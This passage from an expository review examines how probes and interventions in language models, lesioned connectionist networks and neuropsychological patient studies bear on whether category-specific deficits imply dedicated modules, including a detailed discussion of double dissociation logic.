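A probe can find an answer that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose two units have activations x and y, where y is the number of items in a list, and the next layer computes 3x + 0y. The probe can read the count exactly from y, but changing y has no effect on the network's output.

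Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found something similar when they asked models to count identical items. Of the 205 models they tested, all those with a measurable limit lost count, typically after about 50 items and at the latest after 627. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, kept count to 317. Letting models reason before answering did not change the median limit among the 77 models tested both ways. Formatting made a large difference to individual models. One could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did.

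The researchers examined the activations of six open-weight models. At the last token of the prompt, they found a direction from which a probe could read the count, and moved the activations along it to the value for a different count. The answer almost never changed. They then replaced the entire final-layer state at that token with the state from a list of another length. The first token of the answer now matched the other list, even when they reset the value along the probe's direction to the original. At the last token, the direction therefore contained the count but did not determine the answer. It may have mattered earlier, because shifting the activations along it across the list items in the middle layers changed the answers of three models.

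Later processing can also override a correct signal. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list containing "apple" ten times. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model output 8, and the 3-billion-parameter one output 14. Probes predicted the number of repetitions almost perfectly from most layers of both. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward blocks near the end of the networks. In the smaller model, switching off the responsible block left the answer for ten words at 8 and changed the answer for twelve from 8 to 16. In the larger one, replacing the block's output with its average for lists of different words changed the answer from 14 to 11.

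These blocks contributed to the errors, but it is less certain that they overwrote a usable count. Venkatesh trained each probe for repeated words on only 13 prompts, and longer lists made longer prompts, so the probes may have been detecting prompt length instead of the count. In the smaller model, he also applied the network's own output stage to the activations entering the block, and the top answer was 12 for every list he tested from 8 to 15 words. If the true count was present at that point, the output stage could not yet decode it.

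The failure was also selective. The smaller model correctly counted ten repeated 1s or 0s but answered 9 for ten 7s, and it failed on every repeated word or letter tested. The larger model counted ten words correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, so it had a way of counting ten words that the original format did not trigger.

### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

Some language models have ranked 9.11 above 9.8. In 2024, Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for inspecting models, linked this error in a Llama model to units associated with dates and Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so these associations favour the wrong number. Suppressing the units could correct the answer.

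A user of the same tool described a similar fix for letter counting. Llama first answered that "berry" has no r's, but it correctly answered two after the user suppressed units associated with currency and Indian cities. Those units may have interfered because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. Interference might also explain why models in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) counted rare letters 3–14% more accurately than common ones. The paper hypothesizes that common letters carry more associations.

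One corrected answer is weak evidence for interference, because any disturbance might flip an answer that the network only narrowly favors. A researcher should also suppress the same number of unrelated units to see whether that corrects the answer. It would help to test pairs such as 9.2 and 9.4 too, where the larger number is also the later verse. If interference is the cause, suppressing the verse units should leave these answers unchanged.

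Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the error could depend entirely on the format of the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always made it in a question-and-answer format, 95% of the time in a chat format and never in a plainer format. When Sandoval transplanted the attention output of layer 10 from the plainer format into the question-and-answer format, the model gave the right answer. The reverse transplant produced the error. Transplanting the attention output of layer 9 or 11 did not help, and transplanting whole layers produced gibberish.

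Sandoval ran the transplant 1,000 times, but the model was set to always choose its most likely next token, so the runs are nearly copies of a single result. A more informative check used five pairs of numbers. On three pairs, the model did not make the error in either format. Of the other two, the transplant corrected the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 but not that of 10.9 and 10.11. This is evidence that the transplant repairs one question, not decimal comparison as a category.

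Because the question was the same in both formats, the transplant might also have carried over the answer instead of restoring the model's ability to compare numbers. A better test would be to paste activations from a successful comparison whose larger number comes second into a failing one whose larger number comes first. If the model then chose the first number, the transplant would have restored the comparison, but if it chose the second, the transplant might only have carried over the old answer.

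Sandoval also reports that transplanting any eight of layer 10's even-numbered attention heads repaired the error, while no combination of odd-numbered heads did. He concludes that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers, but this pattern comes from one layer and one question, and a head's number is largely an arbitrary label. He found that the features active in each format overlapped by 40–60%, which he interprets as shared components working differently, not as separate circuits for right and wrong answers.

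### Evidence for a dedicated mechanism

None of the six causes requires a mechanism that serves only the failing category. Bad labels for one disease can distort weights that the network uses for every disease, and tokenization affects all words before the first layer processes them. A fault in one identifiable component can also affect more than one category. Dai and Fan found that the same late activations carried the answer when models counted, copied a number or retrieved one. Damaging that part of the network would probably affect all three tasks.

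Stronger evidence for a dedicated mechanism would be a component that the network does not need for other categories and whose repair restores only the failing category. Suppose a network scores 40% on animals, 50% on vehicles and 95% on tools, and an earlier saved version scored 90% on all three. A researcher could copy the weights of one group of units from the earlier version into the current network. If animals rose to 90% while vehicles stayed at 50%, the repair would be specific to animals. If vehicles rose too, to 85%, the units would serve both categories. Tools would be a poor comparison because their score has little room to rise.

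The researcher would also need to remove the same units from the earlier copy and find that only performance on animals got worse. Venkatesh and Sandoval each identified components that affect a particular error, but neither showed that the network could perform other tasks without them.

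## How damage to shared representations can impair one category

A lesion can impair one category much more than another even if no part of the network serves only that category. Modellers have shown this mostly with small networks they built to explain patients such as J.B.R. These networks link the names and appearances of things to knowledge about them. Depending on the model, a category may be vulnerable because its items rely heavily on one kind of information, for instance, or because they resemble one another so closely that a damaged network confuses them. The impairment also depends on the kind of damage and on whether the network keeps learning afterwards.

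### Unequal reliance on kinds of feature

Warrington and Shallice's suggestion that knowledge of living things depends more on sensory qualities, and knowledge of objects more on function, became known as the sensory/functional account. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tested whether this account could explain the patients' impairments without assuming that semantic memory is divided by category. They first gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the things in Warrington and Shallice's study. Half underlined descriptions of appearance, and half underlined descriptions of what the thing does or is for. Definitions of living things contained an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. For non-living things, the averages were 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

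Their network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Sixty of the meaning units were visual and 20 were functional, roughly the overall ratio in the definitions. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, except that names and pictures had no direct link. The network learnt ten living and ten non-living things, each represented by a random pattern. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, while non-living things used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. After 100 passes through the training set, the network could produce each thing's name from its picture and its picture from its name.

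Farah and McClelland then destroyed some of the visual or functional meaning units at random. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19.

| Units destroyed | Living things correct | Non-living things correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of visual units | 70% | 88% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

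This is a double dissociation in a network whose parts are divided by kind of feature, not by category. It is uneven because an average living thing keeps only 2.1 meaning units when every visual unit is lost, while an average non-living thing keeps 9.4 when every functional unit is lost. Four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units, showed gaps in the same directions.

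The account seems to predict that a patient who has lost visual knowledge will still know that parrots talk and cows give milk. But many patients with a deficit for living things also do badly on such facts. Farah and McClelland describe one who identified only 58% of animals from descriptions that left out their appearance, such as "king of the jungle" for a lion.

The network reproduces this because its meaning units support one another. In the pattern for an average living thing, each functional unit is accompanied by about 16.1 visual units and 1.1 other functional units, so destroying all the visual units removes 94% of its support from other meaning units. For a non-living thing, the averages are 9.4 and 5.7, and the loss is 62%. When Farah and McClelland destroyed 99% of the visual units and compared the activity of the functional units with the correct pattern, the match fell from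 1 to 0.65 for living things and to 0.81 for non-living things. The functional units were all intact, but many no longer received enough input to reach their correct values.

A similar lesion accounts for a narrower deficit. Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington described a patient who identified 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from spoken names, compared with 98% and 89% for non-living things. They suggested that the brain might store knowledge separately by category and by route of access, but Farah and McClelland produced a similar pattern by cutting 80% of the connections from their network's name units to its visual meaning units. The network then identified 30% of living things and 66% of non-living things from their names, and everything from pictures.

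All these results depend on visual features making up a much larger share of the features of living things than of nonliving things, and the evidence for that came from dictionaries. Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton objected that "what it does or is for" describes non-visual knowledge too narrowly. It leaves out where an animal lives and what it eats, for example, and counting such facts makes the two categories much more alike. If their proportions were equal, destroying visual units would no longer impair knowledge of living things in particular.

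### Correlated features

Alzheimer's disease damages the brain more diffusely than herpes encephalitis, yet some Alzheimer's patients also have category-specific deficits. In 1998, Joseph Devlin and colleagues proposed a network model that covered both diseases. It stored different types of feature separately but did not separate categories. Its behaviour depended mainly on which features tend to occur together. Fur, four legs and breathing occur together in many animals, while a tool is more likely to have a distinctive feature, such as the teeth of a saw.

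If a lesion removes one of several features that usually occur together, the others can restore it, but once too many are gone the whole group fails. A feature without such partners is lost when its own units are. Living things have more of these correlated features than man-made objects do, so mild damage to Devlin's model tended to impair man-made objects more, while severe damage tended to impair living things more.

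A small invented calculation shows why the order reverses. Suppose that naming a tool requires one particular feature, and naming an animal requires any three out of five. If each feature survives with probability s, the chances of success are

tool = s

animal = 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵.

The network names 80% of tools and 94% of animals when 80% of features survive, but 40% of tools and 32% of animals when only 40% survive. In this network, the way the features support one another produces the crossing curves of a resource artefact.

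Lorraine Tyler and Helen Moss started from similar ideas and predicted the opposite order. They argued that the distinctive features of an animal, such as a tiger's stripes, have few links to other features, so mild damage destroys them first and makes animals hard to tell apart. The distinctive parts of a tool are closely tied to its function, as a saw's teeth are to cutting, and so survive longer. Severe damage would leave only the features that animals share, and patients would then do worse with tools. The prediction depends on which features are correlated, and a modeller has to measure that before using the theory to explain a patient's deficit. When Peter Garrard and colleagues compared Alzheimer's patients at different levels of severity, they did not find the crossing that Devlin's model predicts.

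### Crowded categories

Damage can also impair one category more than others when its members are hard to tell apart. Robert French and Denis Mareschal trained networks on butterflies, which vary little, and chairs, which vary a lot, and then lesioned the networks at random. The networks usually lost butterflies but occasionally lost chairs instead. Tim Gale, John Done and Ray Frank applied the idea to pictures and called it visual crowding.

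The formula from the previous section, best accuracy = Φ(d / 2σ), shows how the same disturbance can impair one category more than another. Suppose two neighbouring animals are 4 units apart in a layer's activity and two neighbouring tools are 8 apart, with a spread σ of 1. An ideal later layer would tell the animals apart 98% of the time and the tools almost always. If damage doubles σ to 2 for both pairs, accuracy falls to 84% for the animals but only to 98% for the tools.

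Crowding is a specific explanation for unequal margins, in which an item's margin is small because similar items are represented close to it. If it is right, the damaged network should recognise an animal with no close neighbours as well as it recognises a tool, and should fail to recognise a tool surrounded by similar tools.

### Removing connections and adding noise

Semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis both damage the front of the temporal lobes, but deficits for living things are common after encephalitis and rare in semantic dementia. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, compared seven patients with each disease. The two groups matched words to pictures about equally well, averaging 90% after encephalitis and 86% in semantic dementia. On a naming test with animals and man-made objects of equal familiarity,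 the encephalitis patients named 72% of the animals and 93% of the objects. The patients with semantic dementia named 48% of the animals and 44% of the objects.

The researchers asked whether different kinds of damage to the same place could produce this contrast. Their network had a visual layer and a verbal layer, linked by a layer of semantic units. Every semantic unit helped represent every item. The network learnt 30 living things and 30 man-made objects, each set divided into six groups of five. Items within each group were alike, but the groups of living things, such as birds and dogs, also shared many features with one another, while the groups of objects, such as cars and boats, had little in common.

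To simulate semantic dementia, Lambon Ralph and colleagues removed random connections into, out of and within the semantic layer. To simulate encephalitis, they added random positive or negative amounts to the weights of the same connections. The heaviest noise had a standard deviation of 0.84, almost as large as the 0.93 of the trained weights. They compared each patient with the model at the level of damage where both scored the same on matching words to pictures. Removing connections made the network equally bad at naming animals and objects, while noise consistently made it worse at animals.

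They describe the first kind of damage as dimming and the second as distortion. Distorted signals are still strong but point in the wrong direction, so the network confuses items that have similar representations, most of which are animals. When signals are dim, similarity is partly an advantage, because the animals lie close together and a weak signal can still settle on one of them, though perhaps the wrong one. The objects lie far apart, so a weak signal may not get close enough to any of them to produce a name.

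Lambon Ralph and colleagues had chosen noise because they expected it to affect animals more, so reproducing the deficit was a weak test. They therefore checked three further predictions, and all three held. Patients with semantic dementia produced fewer names than encephalitis patients with the same level of comprehension, though this was already visible in the naming scores. Their errors were more often omissions or general words, such as "animal" for a fox, whereas the encephalitis patients more often named a similar animal, such as a dog.

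The third prediction was that the category gap should shrink when the objects are as similar to one another as the animals are. When the researchers asked for specific names, such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls Royce", the encephalitis patients correctly named 28% of the animals and 34% of the objects, and the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that these patients had trouble distinguishing similar things, not a deficit for living things as such. With seven patients, 28 pictures and low scores in both categories, the test could easily have missed a moderate gap. Still, a patient who has lost animals as a category should do worse on kinds of bird than on makes of car, and as a group these patients did not clearly do so.

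In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found that the model's results depend on details of its training set. They trained 20 copies of the network on each of two sets of 48 items. One set came with a published version of the model, and they generated the other from a template in an earlier paper on the model. In both sets, animals had more features than objects and were more similar to one another. They damaged each copy in four ways at many levels, and measured the area between the naming curves for objects and for animals. A positive area means the network named objects better than animals.

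| Damage | First training set (95% interval) | Second training set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise added to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Units removed | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| All weights scaled down | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The first set reproduced the 2007 result. With the second, removing connections made the network worse at objects, which is not the pattern seen in semantic dementia. The researchers then generated 19 more versions of the second set. Across all 20, removing connections still tended to make the network worse at objects and noise to make it worse at animals, but the effects of removing units and scaling weights varied too much to show a clear direction.

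The animals in the first set had about 42 features each, and those in the second had about 36. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in the second set more features, the network behaved as it had with the first. Crowding did not explain the difference, because the average distance between the network's internal patterns showed that animals were packed more tightly than objects by almost the same amount in both sets. The researchers conclude that the number of features an item has and its similarity to other items have opposite effects on how well it survives the loss of connections. On this evidence, the model shows an equal deficit only when the two effects happen to balance, and a slightly different training set can upset that balance.

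Guest and her co-authors also doubt that removing connections dims signals, because about half the weights in their networks were negative, so a random lesion removes inhibition as often as excitation. But removing connections does dim the signal on average. Suppose a unit receives +8 from its positive connections and −3 from its negative ones, a total of +5. Removing half of each leaves +4 and −1.5, which halves the total to +2.5. Every unit in the model also has a fixed input of −2, so this unit's net input falls from 3 to 0.5. A random lesion also adds some distortion, because it rarely removes exactly half of each kind. The results for scaled weights are a more serious problem for the theory, because scaling dims every signal without any randomness, and which category suffered still depended on the training set.

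### Wiring and relearning

Lambon Ralph and Rogers, with Chen, later proposed a different explanation of the two diseases in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders* (2017). To base a network's wiring on the brain, they combined results from 49 papers on brain responses to animals and man-made objects to locate the regions involved, and traced the nerve fibres between those regions in 24 people. The network had one layer for each region. Some layers received visual features or words, others handled an object's function and the movements for using it, and a hub, corresponding to the front of the temporal lobe, linked the visual and verbal layers to the rest.

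Fifteen copies of the network learnt 24 animals and 24 tools. In every copy, some layers came to respond more strongly to one category than the other, in the same places as in the brain studies. The function and movement layers, and the layers closely linked to them, responded more strongly to tools, while the hub served both categories.

The researchers call this graded specialization and attribute it to learning and connectivity together. However, they built in more than the connections. They set all the function and movement features to zero for animals, and they made visual units at one end of their layer learn links to the movement layer faster than those at the other end. The copies therefore did not have to learn that tools involve movement or which visual units should specialize in them. The preference for animals at the other end of the visual layer was not specified, but emerged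 because the faster-learning units had partly specialized in tools.

Chen and colleagues then lesioned the network in ways meant to resemble four disorders. Removing hub connections impaired both categories equally, as in semantic dementia. To model encephalitis, they made the same lesion and then retrained the network, because these patients usually have months or years to recover. The gap between animals and tools was very small before retraining and substantial after it. The intact function and movement layers helped the network relearn tools, but animals remained hard to separate because their representations were crowded together. Damage to the function layer and its neighbour modestly impaired performance on tools, as surgeons have found after removing tumours from the corresponding regions. Weakening the visual input made the network slower to name animals.

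If relearning creates the gap, the gap should change in size over time. In the simulations, retraining widened it after severe damage and narrowed it after mild damage. Chen and her co-authors found the same interaction in 19 published cases of encephalitis (p < 0.01) but not in patients with other conditions. Four patients who were tested twice also fit the pattern, as the gap grew in the two more severe cases and shrank in the two milder ones. However, researchers had reported all 19 cases because the patients had a category-specific deficit, and time since the illness is only a rough measure of relearning. Still, neither a fixed store for animals nor the 2007 noise model predicts the interaction.

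The function and movement layers in this network resemble a module for tools, since animals have no features there, but they are not essential for naming tools. Damaging them reduced tool naming only modestly, because the network could usually still produce the name from visual and verbal features.

### The case for domain-specific systems

Caramazza and Shelton proposed in 1998 that the brain divides knowledge by category. They argued that quickly recognising animals and edible plants mattered so much for survival that evolution produced separate systems for them. Other members of one's own species, and perhaps tools, may also have their own systems. The theory predicts deficits only for the few categories that evolution could have favoured.

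Its main support is patients who do not fit the feature-based accounts. Caramazza and Shelton's patient, E.W., was impaired on animals but not on other categories, including fruit and vegetables, which are also living things with many visual features. She was as bad at questions about what animals do as at questions about what they look like. Another patient, M.D., had trouble with fruit and vegetables but not with animals. If knowledge of animals and knowledge of fruit and vegetables both rely on visual knowledge, losing it should impair both.

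The sensory/functional account also implies that losing visual knowledge causes a deficit for living things, but the patient I.W. had poor visual knowledge without such a deficit. Farah herself, with Carol Rabinowitz, described Adam, who suffered brain damage at one day old. At sixteen he still had a severe deficit for living things, covering their appearance and other facts about them, while his knowledge of non-living things was close to normal. If any healthy tissue could learn about any category, the rest of his brain should have taken over in those sixteen years.

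Some gaps between categories remain after controlling for other variables. In two head-injured patients whom Farah and McClelland discuss, whether a thing was living still predicted recognition after a regression controlled for familiarity, complexity, similarity to other objects and other factors. When people blind from birth hear words, some of their brain regions respond more strongly to certain categories, as the same regions do in sighted people, so differences in visual experience cannot explain this pattern.

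Some of these replies are stronger than others. Mutual support between features explains why functional knowledge fails along with visual knowledge, but not why E.W. was equally bad at both. In Farah and McClelland's network, the functional units still matched the correct pattern fairly well (0.65) when nearly all the visual units were gone. Under a different theory of features, E.W. could have lost something that both kinds of knowledge depend on, such as the ability to tell crowded items apart. That theory would have to explain why E.W.'s knowledge of fruit and vegetables survived.

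Some patients lose knowledge of only fruit or only animals, and some researchers think this shows that dividing features into visual and functional is too coarse. Colour and taste may matter more for fruit, and movement for animals. This is plausible, but any pattern of loss can be explained by adding a new kind of feature for each new patient. The features therefore need to be measured in healthy people, independently of the patients' losses.

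The evidence from blind people is easier to answer. When Chen and colleagues trained their network without visual input, the preference for tools remained in the layers linked to function and movement, but the preference for animals in the visual layer disappeared. They cite studies of blind people that found the same combination. Adam's case is harder, because the model doesn't explain a deficit that survived sixteen years of learning. Innate connections could be part of the answer, since they might suit some regions to information about animals without storing any of it in advance. Mahon and Caramazza's more recent work also emphasises connections between regions. The disagreement is then about whether evolution arranged those connections for particular categories or for kinds of information, such as vision and movement, that some categories need more.

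Single cases are also a selected sample, because researchers publish patients whose patterns are striking. An unusual lesion or prior interest can produce such a pattern. Lambon Ralph and colleagues report that of 30 patients with semantic dementia tested with proper controls, only one was worse at living things. Series of patients show what a disease usually does, but they do not explain away E.W. or Adam, and a theory of how knowledge is organised has to allow for both cases.

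### Predictions that separate these mechanisms from a module

Each mechanism makes at least one prediction that differs from what would happen if a lesion had destroyed a module for animals.

| Mechanism | Test | Result the mechanism predicts | Result a lost animal module predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal reliance on features | Non-living things known mainly by their appearance | They fail too | They survive |
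| Correlated features | The same kind of damage at several severities | The worse category changes | Animals are always worse |
| Crowding | Animals and objects with equally close neighbours | The gap shrinks or disappears | The gap remains |
| Kind of damage | Noise and removal at the same place, matched for overall loss | The gap changes size or direction | Animals are worse after both |
| Relearning | Tests before and after retraining | The gap can appear or widen | The gap is there from the start |

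Studies of patients already provide evidence on the first row. The patients Warrington and Shallice studied also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics. Another patient, Y.O.T., had trouble with most man-made things but still knew large outdoor ones such as bridges and windmills. Farah and McClelland suggest that people may know these items mainly by sight, though they did not check this by counting the features of gemstones or windmills.

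Some of the results would not distinguish a modular structure from a distributed one. A network with a partly destroyed animal module could confuse a horse with a donkey just as a crowded shared network does, so confusion between similar animals is compatible with both. Retraining might also widen the gap between animals and tools if a network had lost its animal module and relearnt tools faster with what remained, so testing before retraining is more informative.

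If a layer contains separate animal and tool modules whose units are intermixed, random lesions of that layer should not consistently impair one category more than the other, unless the modules differ in size or in how well they tolerate damage. So when many random lesions of the same layer all impair animals more, the cause is more likely to be a property of the animals, such as how closely they resemble one another or how many features they have. A researcher can test this in an artificial network by training new copies on altered items, in which the tools closely resemble one another and the animals do not, and repeating the lesions. If tools now fail first, the selective loss of animals came from the structure of the items.

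## What a double dissociation shows

Most of the mechanisms described so far make one category fail before another. A double dissociation, in which one lesion mainly impairs one category and a second lesion mainly impairs the other, is harder to explain without separate components for each category. Neuropsychologists long treated this pattern as the best evidence for modules. Modellers have since produced it in networks built without a module for either category.

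### The argument from opposite deficits

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955, as Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may serve vision in particular, or sight may simply be the more vulnerable of the two abilities. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had lost touch and kept sight. Applied to animals and tools, the argument runs:

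1. One lesion impairs performance on animals and spares tools.
2. Another lesion impairs performance on tools and spares animals.
3. The two systems had the same organisation before the damage.
4. Each lesion took something away and left the remaining parts working as before.
5. Therefore the system has separate modules for animals and tools.

Davies lists the third and fourth premises among the field's standing assumptions. The third is certainly true of two lesioned copies of the same artificial network, but it may be false of networks trained from different starting weights. The fourth needs checking even without retraining, because units that survive a lesion may receive different inputs.

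A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that rats got worse at running a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but losing as much as 50% did not affect their running of a simpler maze. If the complex maze merely needs more cortex, no lesion can destroy the simple habit and spare the complex one, so a single rat with that pattern would refute the explanation. One case must do better than the other on the first task and worse on the second, because performance curves that cross can otherwise imitate a double dissociation.

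The first four premises also support a weaker conclusion, that each lesion removed something necessary for one category but not for the other. The further inference to separate modules is disputed. Teuber said that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation, but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. He later defended the inference as a pragmatic argument.

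*Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment* (Hillis and Caramazza, 1991) describes two patients. One had disproportionate trouble with animal words, while the other had kept them disproportionately well. From this double dissociation, Hillis and Caramazza drew the disputed inference that the brain organises word meanings by category. Both patients had damage mainly in the left temporal lobe. Teuber's definition of a double dissociation required different lesion sites, but cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the organisation of the mind more than that of the brain, had dropped this condition.

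### Shared systems that produce the pattern

Tim Shallice's 1988 book lists several kinds of non-modular system that can produce double dissociations. Bullinaria mentions three of them: topographic maps, overlapping processing regions and coupled systems. The visual cortex is a topographic map, in which neighbouring places handle neighbouring parts of the visual field. Damage at two places can cause blindness in two different parts of the field, yet the map has no natural boundary between those places. Overlapping regions can also produce a double dissociation. If a network uses units 1 to 70 of a layer to process animals and units 31 to 100 to process tools, removing the first 30 units impairs only animals and removing the last 30 impairs only tools, although both categories use the 40 units in between.

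Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives everyday examples, such as one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Both foods pass through the same digestive system, and only some small chemical step differs. The inference from a double dissociation to separate parts still partly holds, because that step is specific to one food, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole system is divided.

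In another of Chater's examples, one athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each can still manage the other event, because the events put pressure on different parts of the same hand. In a third example, people rely on back-up strategies. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. A task that survives a lesion can therefore be done without the missing part, but that part may still normally play a role in it.

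Bullinaria also credits John Dunn and Kim Kirsner (1988) with showing that the inference has no general justification. Two cases supply only two data points, and changes in a single quantity can produce both if that quantity helps one task and hinders the other. Suppose a network has to label each picture as an animal or a tool and gets 90% of both right. Damage that shifts its preference towards "animal" might give 97% on animals and 50% on tools, and a shift towards "tool" would give the reverse. Together these results form a double dissociation, even though only the network's preference changed.

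Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which the two scores move in opposite directions between some conditions and together between others. In this example, a third lesion that left both scores at 60% would complete the pattern, since a change of preference cannot lower both. The researcher would then know that at least two quantities had varied, but these could be the preference and the general quality of the signal, neither of which is a module for a category.

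### Concrete and abstract words

David Plaut examined a double dissociation in a trained network in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). It resembled one between two patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". C.A.V. read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so different amounts of a single resource cannot explain the difference between their scores.

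Bullinaria describes the layers of the network, which Plaut and Shallice had built two years earlier. Thirty-two units represented letters at particular positions in a word. They fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. A second set of 10 hidden units linked meaning to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning and sound layers each had 10 clean-up units, which received the layer's activity and sent signals back to it. Over several cycles, these signals moved an inaccurate pattern towards one the network had learnt. The network learnt 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

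Removing connections from the letter units to the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, attribute the difference to the number of features in a word's meaning. A concrete word activates many meaning units, so the clean-up units can recover it from a poor letter signal. An abstract word activates few, so it depends more on an accurate signal. The network processed both kinds of word through all the same layers, and Plaut concluded that the specialisation behind the deficits did not correspond in any transparent way to the network's structure.

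In *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, however, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) point out that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could cause either impairment, though each pathway had a typical deficit. They then looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer.

In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) used a network that linked 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten copies from different starting weights on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, stopping when the network was about equally good at both. They then made ten duplicates of each trained copy and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one pathway, which gave 100 damaged networks at each level of damage.

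Damage between letters and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level some networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only concrete deficits. The first result undermines any inference from two opposite cases to two separate locations, because damage to the same pathway produced both. The second suggests that the network had developed a partial division of labour, which is how Malharin and colleagues interpret it.

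Their measure makes both results harder to interpret. They calculated the distance between the network's pattern of meaning and the correct one instead of counting reading errors, and they accepted any network with a larger distance for concrete words as an example of a concrete deficit. Some of those differences may be too small to matter. The measure can also favour abstract words. If damage silenced every meaning unit, a word with 16 features would be at a distance of 4 from its correct pattern, and a word with 4 features would be at a distance of only 2. Part of the concrete deficit could therefore arise because concrete words have more features to lose.

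### Why network size matters

Bullinaria and Chater reached the opposite conclusion from Plaut in the same year. They found that distributed networks show only single dissociations, apart from artefacts of small size. Small networks produced double dissociations, as models by Wood in 1978 and Sartori in 1988 had done, but these disappeared as the networks grew. In a small network, a single unit can matter so much to a few items that it acts as a module for them.

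Bullinaria measures this with the contribution ratio, which compares one unit's contribution to the input of a unit in the next layer with the total:

C = one unit's contribution / sum of all the contributions.

Suppose three units contribute +12, −9 and +2, for a total of +5. The ratio of the first unit's contribution to the total is 2.4, and removing that unit changes the total to −7, which reverses the output. If 100 units contributed 0.05 each, the total would still be +5, but every ratio would be 0.01 and removing any one unit would barely change the total.

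Bullinaria trained two networks, one with 30 hidden units and one with 100, on the same mixture of regular and irregular items. For each network, he calculated 10,000 ratios of a single contribution to the total it belonged to. Very few ratios exceeded 1 in the larger network, but many were far above 1 in the smaller one, where removing a single contribution could therefore change the output wildly. He estimates that avoiding this artefact takes tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

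Plaut's network was small, with only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer. Losing a few connections could have badly impaired some words and spared others. With only 40 words in all, the impaired ones would sometimes have been mostly concrete or mostly abstract by chance. This would explain why damage to one pathway could produce either deficit, but not why damage to the two pathways typically produced opposite deficits, because chance effects should average out over many lesions.

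The simpler network may have a similar problem. Each word has at most four letters, so a meaning unit receives at most four direct contributions from active letter units, however many connections the pathway has. It can receive many more from other meaning units. Malharin and colleagues found that results varied less after damage among the meaning units, as expected if each contribution there was a smaller share of the total. The number of units in a network is therefore only a rough guide, and measuring the ratios in the layer under study is safer.

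Bullinaria accepts Plaut's typical deficits and thinks the remaining disagreement is about the word "module". Both agree that abstract words depend more on the direct connections and concrete words more on clean-up. Plaut found modules if any two locations that differ in this way count as modules, but not if each must serve only one kind of word. Bullinaria suggests that modellers might do better to avoid the word and describe what their models do.

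If we define a module by which inputs need it, then whether Plaut found modules depends on how unequal the deficits were. When lesions to a pathway usually impair processing of one kind of input more, but some random lesions to the same pathway do the opposite, the pattern is closer to the two kinds of input relying to different degrees on shared parts.

The claim that large distributed networks show only single dissociations also has exceptions. Bullinaria himself produced a double dissociation by combining two kinds of damage in his network of 100 hidden units. McClelland and Lupyan obtained a larger effect by disturbing the development of a network that formed English past tenses. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned to get 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exception verbs right. When they instead left the regular ending out of 60% of the training examples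 that should have had it, the network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exception verbs right. Without either disturbance, it got every verb right.

The second disturbance changed the training examples without removing any part of the network, so the pair cannot identify two modules. McClelland and Lupyan don't defend it as a realistic model of any child's impairment, but it does show that two different kinds of causes can have opposite effects on a single mechanism.

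### Extreme cases among many lesions

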